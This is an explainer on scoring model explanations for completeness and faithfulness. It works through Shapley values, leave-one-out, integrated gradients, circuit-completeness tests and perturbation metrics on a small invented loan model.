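# Scoring model explanations for completeness, faithfulness and consistency, and how SHAP values and attention maps fare

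## What an explanation score measures

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to people. Most of its methods take a model, a single input and the resulting output, and return an explanation of why the model produced that output. An explanation score is a number that rates this explanation, much as accuracy rates the model's predictions.

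Explanations most clearly need scoring when they carry legal weight. In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". When a model too complex to read makes the decision, researchers have proposed using an explanation method to produce those reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the regulation's text and the purposes of the underlying law both require reasons that match the real basis of the decision. The applicant usually cannot tell such reasons from ones that merely sound right.

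### Attributions and rationales

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, showing how much each feature contributed to one output of the model. The features might be income and savings in a loan model, words in a text model, or pixels or patches in an image model. A coloured overlay called a heat map often displays the numbers. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) sorted 312 papers that each introduced an explanation method and found that the most common type was feature importance, which includes attributions.

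A rationale is a subset of the input features, or a written statement, offered as the reason for an output. *ERASER* (2019), an early shared benchmark for explanations of language models, uses rationales of the first kind, snippets of the input text that support the answer. Any attribution can be reduced to a rationale by keeping the few features with the highest numbers and discarding the numbers. An attention map is a picture or table of the weights with which a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) combines information from its input positions. People often read it as if it were an attribution.

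### Three questions

Completeness is whether the explanation accounts for the whole output. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to exactly the difference between the output and the output for some comparison input. A later section tests this. In the looser, everyday sense, a "complete" explanation names every feature that mattered, which is called coverage here.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did. An attribution that gives a large number to a feature the model did not use is unfaithful, even if its numbers sum to the correct total.

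Consistency measures whether an explanation stays the same when it should. Running the same method twice on the same input should give the same explanation, and a trivial change to the input that doesn't affect the model's behaviour shouldn't affect the explanation either. But an explanation that stayed the same while the model's behaviour changed would be wrong.

Nauta and colleagues describe completeness as "the whole truth" and correctness, their word for faithfulness, as "nothing but the truth". They list twelve properties in all, including the size of the explanation and its fit with the user's needs. A high score on one property doesn't guarantee a high score on the others. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, gives two extreme examples. A heat map that highlights an entire image includes every region that mattered,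 but it is unlikely to be correct. A method that names the same concept for every input is highly consistent but useless.

Papers use these terms inconsistently, so a reader who compares scores across papers should look at the formula before the name. Dembinsky and colleagues merge completeness and correctness into one criterion, fidelity, because they argue that leaving out a key feature and adding an irrelevant one both misrepresent the model. They use "coverage" for a separate property, whether a method can produce an explanation for every input. Shanklin and colleagues found authors who use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness.

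### What the score should leave out

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating it from faithfulness. In their example, a model makes decisions, and a second component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a sentence justifying each one. These sentences will read well because the training rewarded that, but nothing in the set-up ties them to how the model reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg then imagine a judge who reads such a text next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who takes it for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since a clumsy one would at least have made the judge wary.

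*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also defines plausibility as independent of whether the model got the answer right. An explanation score should leave out the model's accuracy too. Suppose an image model labels a photograph "bird" and the heat map highlights the branch instead of the bird. The method may have failed, or the model may really recognise birds by their branches, in which case the map is an accurate report of a bad model. The map alone isn't enough to tell which. Dembinsky and colleagues note that either misreading does damage, because people lose trust in a model that works or gain trust in one that does not. The same separation applies to written explanations. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, under which a faithful explanation describes the model's decision-making and need not contain a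 correct argument for the task. If a model reaches the right diagnosis through bad reasoning, a faithful explanation describes that bad reasoning.

### Why scoring is hard

Checking an explanation directly would require a description of the model's actual reasoning on that input, and a developer who had one would not need an explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People asked to rate an explanation can only compare it with how they would have decided, which measures plausibility. The two also rule out human-written correct answers, because a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes just as well as its successes, and such labels bias the test towards what the model ought to have done.

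Faithfulness has to be tested indirectly. If a heat map marks one word as decisive, deleting that word should change the output, and a tester can check this without knowing anything else about the model. Most faithfulness scores use some version of this idea, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard versions can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg add that such tests are far better at exposing an unfaithful method than at certifying a faithful one, because a single counterexample is enough to show that a method is unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined tester will always find a counterexample somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore rather have scores that show how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs than a verdict of faithful or not.

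### A loan model small enough to read

An explanation can be checked against a known correct answer only when the model is simple enough to write down. The following invented model decides on loans from three yes-or-no features, each coded 1 or 0: savings, a good income, and a long time in the same job (job tenure).

approval score = 0.10 + 0.25 × savings + 0.40 × income × job tenure

Savings add 0.25 regardless of the other inputs. A good income and long job tenure together add 0.40, but either one alone adds nothing.

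The applicant has all three, written (1,1,1), and scores 0.75. An attribution compares the input being explained with a reference input, which many papers call the baseline. Here the reference is (0,0,0), an applicant with none of the three, who scores 0.10. The difference to explain is therefore 0.65.

Attributions depend on the choice of reference. If the same applicant is compared with somebody who has the income and the tenure but no savings, and who scores 0.50, the gap shrinks to 0.25. Savings now account for all of it, and the attributions for income and tenure drop to zero, although the model and the applicant have not changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that an attribution is meaningful only together with them.

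Both attributions below are computed by removing features from the model's input and recording how the score changes. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature in practice means replacing its value so that the model can no longer use it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods based on removal and catalogued the ways they do it. Some substitute zero or a default value, some average over values drawn from the data, and some train a new model without the feature. A rule that determines the model's output when only some features are known is called a value function and written v(S), where S is the set of known features. The rule for the loan model is the simplest available, setting each removed feature to its reference value, 0.

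| Features known | Score v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| savings | 0.35 |
| income | 0.10 |
| tenure | 0.10 |
| savings, income | 0.35 |
| savings, tenure | 0.35 |
| income, tenure | 0.50 |
| all three | 0.75 |

### Two attributions for one applicant

The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect on the output over all orders in which the features could be added (six orders for three features). For each order, the calculation starts from the reference, adds the applicant's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in score when it is added.

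| Order of adding | Savings | Income | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings, income, tenure | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| savings, tenure, income | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| income, savings, tenure | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| income, tenure, savings | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| tenure, savings, income | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| tenure, income, savings | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.20** | **0.20** |

Savings adds 0.25 in every row. Income and tenure add 0.40 only when both are present, so whichever comes later gets credited with the full 0.40. Each comes later in three of the six orders, so each averages 0.20.

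Listing orders becomes hopeless quickly (ten features have more than 3.6 million), and the usual formula groups together the orders that give the same result. For a feature i in a model with n features it reads

φ(i) = Σ ( s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and s is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in score when i joins the features in S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. For income, the four possible sets are none, savings, tenure, and savings with tenure, and their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Income changes the score by 0.40 when tenure is already there and by nothing otherwise, so its value is 0.40 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 0.20, as in the table.

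Leave-one-out is the quicker method. Starting with all of the applicant's features, it removes one, records the drop in the score, and puts the feature back. Removing savings lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.50, a drop of 0.25. Removing either income or tenure alone lowers it to 0.35, a drop of 0.40.

| | Savings | Income | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

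Savings rank first by Shapley value and last by leave-one-out, so a lender who reported only the top reason would name savings under the first method and income or tenure under the second. Either row would look plausible in a report to the applicant. All the numbers are positive, income and tenure get equal values because they play identical roles, and savings get 0.25, which matches the formula.

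Both rows are correct, but they measure different things about the same model. The leave-one-out figure for income means that if this applicant lost the income and kept everything else, the score would fall by 0.40, which is what an applicant worried about losing income would want to know. Covert and colleagues connect this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which removes a suspected cause to see whether the effect disappears too. The Shapley figure means that income's share is 0.20 when the 0.65 is divided among the three features according to the Shapley rule. In the terms of Covert and colleagues, the two methods remove features in the same way and analyse the same model behaviour, and differ only in how they summarise the results.

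Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, prefer the Shapley value and make a good case against removing one feature at a time. The logical expression "1 OR 1" is true, and it stays true if either value is hidden. Leave-one-out therefore scores both inputs as irrelevant, which is absurd. In the loan model it errs the other way, crediting income and tenure each with the full 0.40 that they produced jointly. The Shapley value handles both cases because it also measures a feature's effect when others are absent. In the OR example, Štrumbelj and Kononenko remove a value by averaging over both possibilities, so the expected result with both inputs hidden is 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 is split into 1/8 for each input.

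Still, the even split is a convention. Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend it by arguing that a joint effect would not exist without each of the features involved, so each is equally responsible. That is a reasonable principle of fairness, but the model simply multiplies income by tenure, without dividing the effect between them. Neither row of the table shows this, so an applicant who read "income 0.20" could not tell that income contributes nothing without tenure.

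### Where the value and the scoring came from

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in 1951. His 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, starts from the field's assumption that players can put a value on any prospect before them. Having to play a game is itself a prospect, so the theory needs a way to determine what a game is worth to each player. To explain a model with this method, one treats the features as the players and the model's output as what they win together.

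Several groups used Shapley values to explain models before the approach became popular. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) list three earlier methods built on Shapley's equations, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko's. They introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), now the name of a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for a model's features. They showed that six existing methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, and that only Shapley values give such explanations three properties they considered desirable, one of which is that the explanation adds up to the model's output.

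Work on scoring explanations lagged behind work on producing them. Among the 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that Nauta and colleagues examined, one in three supported its new method only with hand-picked examples that looked right, and one in five ran a study with users. Since then, the field has lacked agreement on scores more than it has lacked scores. By January 2025, Dembinsky and colleagues could collect 362 publications that each proposed a metric or a variant of one, and they sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

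## Checking whether an explanation is complete

Researchers use "complete" for at least three properties. Two are a correct total and full coverage. The third applies to explanations built from a model's internal parts, such as neurons, and requires those parts to account for all of the behaviour being explained. An explanation can be complete in one sense and badly incomplete in another, so each sense needs its own check.

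### The sum rule

An attribution φ for an input x satisfies the sum rule if

φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(n) = f(x) − f(reference)

where f is the model and n the number of features. The rule has a different name in almost every branch of the literature. Sarpong and Commey list "efficiency" for Shapley values, "local accuracy" for SHAP, "completeness" for integrated gradients and "summation-to-delta" for DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference backwards through a network.

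Checking it takes four steps:

1. Fix the output that the attribution explains. A classifier's probability and the raw score behind it (the logit) are different numbers, and an attribution for one will not add up to the other.
2. Run the model on the input and on the reference, and subtract.
3. Add up all the attributions, including those too small to display.
4. Divide the gap between the two results by the difference from step 2, and compare it with a tolerance chosen beforehand.

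If a method computes its numbers exactly, the only acceptable gap is rounding error, and even 0.1% suggests a bug. For approximate methods, a larger gap is acceptable, perhaps a few per cent. If the input and the reference have nearly the same output, the division in step 4 makes trivial errors look huge, so an absolute tolerance works better.

In the loan model the difference is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. The Shapley values pass because they add up to 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.65. Leave-one-out fails because it gives 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 1.05, which is 0.40 too high because it counts the joint effect of income and tenure twice. On "1 OR 1", leave-one-out gives both inputs zero, so the total is too low. Failing the check doesn't make the individual numbers false, but it means they shouldn't be read as shares of the score.

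Shapley values always pass the completeness check, and the table of orders for the loan model shows why. Adding the features one at a time takes the score from 0.10 to 0.75 in every order, so each row adds up to 0.65. The Shapley values are the average of the rows, so they also add up to 0.65.

### Integrated gradients

A model's gradient is the rate at which its output changes when a feature changes slightly. It is quick to compute but describes the model only at the input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the problem with a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then flattens out. The output grows by 0.993 between the reference x = 0 and the input x = 1, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 5 × exp(−5) = 0.034. An attribution that multiplies the gradient by the input therefore gives the model's only feature 0.034 and misses about 97% of the change, an effect known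 as saturation.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over the straight line from the reference r to the input:

IG(i) = (x(i) − r(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) dα, with the gradient taken at r + α(x − r)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the reference to the input. For the saturated model, the integral of 5 × exp(−5α) is 1 − exp(−5) = 0.993, which is the whole difference in output. The sum rule holds for any model that is smooth enough along the line. Added over all features, the terms inside the integral give the rate at which the output changes with α, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

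Integrated gradients evaluates the loan formula for applicants with fractional features, such as half a good income. No such applicants exist, but the formula can still be calculated for them. At each point on the line, all three features equal α, so the gradient for income is 0.40 × tenure = 0.40α, which averages 0.20. Savings get 0.25 and tenure gets 0.20, so integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in this case.

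In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and the sum check is most useful here. For the saturated model, taking the gradient at the far end of each step gives 0.874 with 20 steps, which is 12% short, and 0.985 with 300 steps, which is less than 1% short. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step gives 0.991 with only 20 steps. A tester who finds a gap can increase the number of steps until it closes.

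### Which methods satisfy the rule

Sarpong and Commey's survey includes a table of methods and the mathematical rules they satisfy. Its entries for the sum rule are as follows.

| Family | Satisfies the rule | Only under conditions | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (averages over sets or orders of features) | exact Shapley, KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP, GradientSHAP | DeepSHAP | |
| Path (adds up gradients along a route) | integrated gradients and four variants | | |
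| Gradient and backpropagation (sends a signal back through the network) | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, FullGrad | gradient × input, HiResCAM | saliency, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Deconvnet, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM |
| Perturbation (changes the input and records the output) | | LIME | occlusion, meaningful perturbations, RISE |

Gradient × input, for instance, satisfies the rule only if the model is linear. Occlusion is leave-one-out applied to patches of an image, so it belongs in the last column. Two of the methods that pass, layer-wise relevance propagation and FullGrad, divide up f(x) itself, without subtracting a reference output. In the loan model their numbers should add up to 0.75, so a tester who expected 0.65 would wrongly report a fault.

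### What a correct total leaves open

Sarpong and Commey point out that methods built to satisfy the rule pass the check trivially. The rule is a single equation with one unknown per feature, so a program that always assigned the full difference to the first feature and zero to the rest would pass on every input.

The sum check also misses some estimation errors. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the outputs for a sample of feature sets, and it constrains the fit to give the correct total, however small the sample. Averaging over a sample of feature orders also gives the correct total regardless of sample size. For the loan applicant, a program that tried only the order savings, income, tenure would report 0.25, 0 and 0.40, which add up to the correct 0.65 even though income and tenure are each wrong by 0.20. The sum check can therefore detect too few steps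 in integrated gradients, but not too few samples in these two estimators.

Choosing a reference does not help either. For example, the reference (0,1,0) is a person with a good income but no savings and a short time in the job. This person also scores 0.10, so the difference to explain is still 0.65. The applicant and the reference have the same income, so income gets 0. Tenure now adds 0.40 in every order, because the income it depends on is already present. The Shapley values are 0.25 for savings, 0 for income and 0.40 for tenure, which again add up to 0.65.

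Both attributions are correct for their own reference, but the second leaves income out of the explanation. A lender could hide an awkward reason by choosing a reference with the same value for that feature, and every total would still be correct.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that explanation methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes (cited in Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution*).

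### Coverage

Coverage is the fraction of relevant features that the explanation names. Calculating it requires knowing which features affected the output, and for most models nobody knows this. In the loan example, the formula shows that all three features contribute to this applicant's score.

| Explanation | Sum (target 0.65) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference (0,0,0) | 0.65 | 3 of 3 |
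| Shapley values, reference (0,1,0) | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.05 | 3 of 3 |
| Savings only, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 of 3 |

Leave-one-out has full coverage but fails the sum check, while the Shapley values for (0,1,0) pass it despite missing a feature. A lender legally required to name all the principal reasons would care more about the last column.

In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa (2025) creates the test data so that the relevant features are known. Each of the 11 datasets has 48 features, and rules determine the labels from a few of them. The completeness score is recall, the share of the relevant features that the explanation names. An explanation that named all 48 would score perfectly, so Moustafa adds a second score, conciseness, which penalises naming irrelevant features.

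The verbal definition of conciseness is the share of named features that are relevant, but the formula is one minus the false positive rate, which divides the wrongly named features by all the irrelevant ones. Suppose a rule uses two features, and an explanation names both of them plus two of the 46 irrelevant ones. Only half of the named features are relevant, but the formula gives 1 − 2/46, or 96%. With so many irrelevant features, adding a few to an explanation barely lowers its score. In the same framework, Moustafa also uses "completeness" in a different sense, to mean the percentage of inputs for which a method produces an acceptable explanation.

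### Complete circuits

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model through its internal parts instead of its input features. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind a small grammatical skill of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences.

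The circuit they found consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. To test it, they switched off the other heads by replacing each one's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model, F(C) that of the circuit, and ∖K the instruction to switch off the parts in K as well. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

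- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit there is some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so that v does some work.

Without the minimality criterion, the entire model would count as a perfect explanation of itself. Faithfulness here compares only the outputs of the circuit and the model, while completeness comes closer to testing whether both work in the same way.

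Wang and colleagues explain the need for completeness with a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. An explanation that names only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If the tester switches off the named circuit, the explanation has no circuit left to do the task, but the model can still do it with the other. This is the same OR structure that makes leave-one-out fail, and GPT-2 small contains something like it. When the researchers switched off the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

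The 26-head circuit missed the model's logit difference by 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the performance. Testing completeness was harder, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Switching off random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between circuit and model. But a greedy search, which built up the set of switched-off heads step by step to widen the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues concluded that their circuit fails the hardest tests.

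They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some others. Its performance differed from the model's by only 0.1, so a tester who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred it to the full circuit, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how the direction of an experiment can cause a search to miss backups. Noising disrupts one part of a normal run, and denoising repairs one part of a disrupted run. The loan model has the same asymmetry. Removing income or tenure from the full application shows that each matters, while adding either one to the blank reference shows nothing. With an OR, where either input is enough, removing one shows nothing, while adding one shows that it matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two kinds of experiment to recover both patterns,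 and finds that OR connections typically link backup paths.

Other researchers have made the criterion more manageable by testing fewer subsets. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests a single case, identifying which other parts become important once a given main set is removed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the whole circuit it found and repeats the search on what remains. In all four models, the second search found almost nothing. This is decent evidence against a compact backup, but the paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

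Circuit benchmarks now use a rescaled form of faithfulness:

Faith(k) = (L(k) − L(0)) / (L(all) − L(0))

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests a circuit, made up of a model's highest-ranked parts, by keeping those parts at their normal values and giving the rest values from a contrasting input. Its main score is the area under the curve of the resulting logit difference as the circuit grows to include the whole model. Arora and colleagues lead the ranking with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so the winning circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer several times over. Wang and colleagues' formula would count this as an error. Arora and colleagues warn that overshooting at some sizes can hide shortfalls at others, and they also measure how often the circuit prefers the right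 answer.

### Scoring the part nobody can read

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic take a different approach in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a second network, called a transcoder, to stand in for some of the model's layers. Its units, also called features, tend to respond to one recognisable concept each, unlike most neurons. For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, which traces influence from the words of the prompt through these features to the model's next word. The graph includes "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so its output matches the model's exactly by construction. A useful score therefore has to measure how much the error nodes contribute to that output.

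*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives short definitions of two such scores, which Ameisen and colleagues use. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt words rather than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of paths from prompt to output that run entirely through features. A path with one error node can still count partially toward completeness, but it doesn't count toward replacement.

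On one example prompt, a transcoder whose features can write to all later layers scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores hardly differ, but separate transcoders produce longer chains (on another prompt, an average of 3.7 steps against 2.3), and each step can add error. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features, only about half of a three-step chain is free of error.

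A full graph is far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it and count the removed nodes as error, which lowers the completeness score. For one prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87. Their default setting cut it to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. They deliberately did not score the even simpler diagrams in their paper, because these omit parts that are necessary but dull. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter version of the score that credits only features belonging to a group in the simplified graph, so its completeness scores are not comparable with those of Ameisen and colleagues.

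The 2026 work on turn-averaged features applies both scores to 300 conversations of two to six turns. Features trained to summarise a whole turn scored better than word-by-word features averaged afterwards. As with the sum rule, though, a perfect score can be reached trivially. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons, and the replacement score reaches 1.0 when all of them are included, but the resulting graph is unreadable. Scores are comparable only between graphs with a similar number of active units. At practical sizes, one of the two kinds of transcoder tested beat plain neurons and the other did not.

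Error nodes at least make a gap visible. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph clearly could not explain the refusal. Other omissions do not appear in the graph at all, so it could have a completeness score of 1.0 despite them. For example, the method takes the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain how they arise. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph attributes the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the key step, in which the model finds that word because it followed "Aunt" before.

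## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

In each of the following tests, the tester removes or alters part of the input, reruns the model, and compares the change in output with the explanation. The tests differ in which features are removed, what replaces them, and how the score is calculated. On the loan model, these differences determine which attribution scores best.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

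*ERASER* defines two scores for a rationale R, each computed from the model, one text and R. Each score is a difference in f, the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose for the full text x.

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the rationale was removed. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the rationale alone was nearly enough to support the prediction. Confusingly, a high sufficiency score means the rationale was insufficient. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the rationale, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text.

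To score an attribution this way, the tester first has to reduce it to a rationale. ERASER keeps the k highest-ranked words, where k is the average length of the rationales that people marked for the same dataset. An alternative version repeats the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averages the results.

As a baseline, ERASER also ranks the words at random. On film reviews, the explanation method LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness, against 0.058 for random rankings, and 0.093 for sufficiency, against 0.330. On reports of medical trials, where the model performed badly, LIME scored only 0.006 for comprehensiveness, against −0.001 for random rankings. When a model hardly responds to the evidence, there is little for any explanation to identify. Some later papers therefore divide the drop by the drop for a blank input, which makes scores from different models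 easier to compare.

In the loan model, the top feature is savings by Shapley value and income by leave-one-out (income ties with job tenure, which gives the same results). Comprehensiveness is 0.25 for Shapley and 0.40 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out was certain to score at least as high, because it ranks each feature by its single-feature comprehensiveness.

Sufficiency gives the opposite result. An applicant with only savings scores 0.35, which is 0.40 short of the full score. An applicant with only a good income scores 0.10, which is 0.65 short, so Shapley does better on this test. Both results make sense because this applicant needs the income to reach the full score, but the income adds nothing by itself.

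Both results reverse if the rationale may contain two features, so that Shapley scores better on comprehensiveness and leave-one-out scores better on sufficiency. Shapley's top two features are savings and either income or tenure, with a comprehensiveness of 0.65 and a sufficiency of 0.40. Leave-one-out's top two are income and tenure, with a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.25.

### Deletion and insertion curves

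Image researchers usually avoid choosing k by removing everything bit by bit. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two such tests, which take in a model, an image and a ranking of its pixels. The deletion test goes as follows:

1. Record the model's probability for the class it predicted.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value and record the probability again.
3. Continue down the ranking until the image is blank.
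4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If p(k) is the probability after k of n equal steps, the area is

area = Σ ( p(k−1) + p(k) ) / 2n, summed over k = 1 to n

In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good, because removing the pixels the model relies on makes the probability fall sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

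In the loan model, removing features in Shapley order lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.50 and then 0.10, where it stays after the third removal, for an area of 0.342. Leave-one-out order gives 0.35, 0.35 and 0.10, for an area of 0.375. Its first removal lowers the score more, but its second has no effect because tenure doesn't matter once income is gone. Shapley order does better on both deletion, where a smaller area is better, and insertion, where a larger area is better (0.375 against 0.342).

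Petsiuk and colleagues used these tests to support their own explanation method, RISE. On the ImageNet photo collection, with a standard image model (ResNet-50), RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM, which uses the model's gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE makes its maps by dimming random parts of the image and averaging the masks, weighted by the model's output. The tests alter images in almost the same way, which probably gives RISE an advantage.

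Petsiuk and colleagues fill in removed pixels differently in their insertion and deletion tests. For insertion, they restore pixels onto a blurred version of the image. If an oval patch were restored onto a plain background, the model may see a balloon, and a blurred background makes this less likely because it has no sharp edges. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good model can guess what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

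According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. This is reasonable, but the paper also introduces a method that scores best on deletion.

### Predicting the size of the change

Multiplying every attribution by ten would change none of the scores so far, because they use only the ranking. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test that also uses the sizes of the numbers:

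infidelity = mean over I of ( I·φ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses. I·φ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, calculated by multiplying each feature's change by its attribution and adding up the results. The square bracket is the change in output that the tester observes. The score is zero if every prediction is right, and lower is better.

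In the loan model, removing any feature changes its value from 1 to 0, so the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' attributions.

| Removed | Observed drop | Shapley predicts | Leave-one-out predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| income | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| tenure | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| savings, income | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| savings, tenure | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
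| income, tenure | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| all three | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.05 |

Shapley's infidelity is 0.027 whether the tester removes single features or pairs. Leave-one-out's is 0 for single features and 0.053 for pairs. Leave-one-out therefore scores better than Shapley on the first test and worse on the second, although the model, the applicant and both attributions are the same.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When the tester removes one feature at a time, leave-one-out has the lowest possible infidelity. When the tester makes tiny changes to single features, the gradient is the best explanation. If the only test is to remove all the features at once, every attribution that satisfies the sum rule is equally good. Shapley values are best under a particular weighting of feature sets. For three features, this weighting treats all single features and pairs equally,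 and the two loan attributions tie at 0.027 on those six removals. The weight on removing all three is infinite, which breaks the tie in favor of Shapley.

Yeh and colleagues treat this as a strength, because one formula covers many explanation methods and a new choice of I produces a new method. For someone comparing existing methods, it is more of a problem, because the choice of changes nearly determines which method scores best. That choice therefore needs a justification based on how people will use the explanation. For images, Yeh and colleagues justify removing square patches by noting that removing scattered pixels loses very little information, because the neighbouring pixels are still there.

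Faithfulness correlation is a close relative. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as

faithfulness correlation = corr over S of ( Σ φ(i) for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S at the reference) )

where S runs over feature sets of one fixed size. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. A correlation ignores scale, so an attribution with every number ten times too large can still score 1.

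On the loan model, Shapley scores −1 for single features and +1 for pairs, while leave-one-out scores +1 for single features and −1 for pairs. The scores are this extreme only because the model is so small. There are three sets of each size, and two of them always have identical numbers. Still, a tester who tried only one size would give one attribution the best possible score and the other the worst.

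Larger models have too many feature sets to try them all. Bhatt and colleagues draw sets at random and acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate. BEExAI's *Metrics*, the documentation of a software toolkit for scoring explanations, gives a default of 20 draws, with each set containing 20% of the features. With ten features, that covers at most 20 of the 45 possible pairs. The toolkit also calculates comprehensiveness and sufficiency using the top 30% of features by default.

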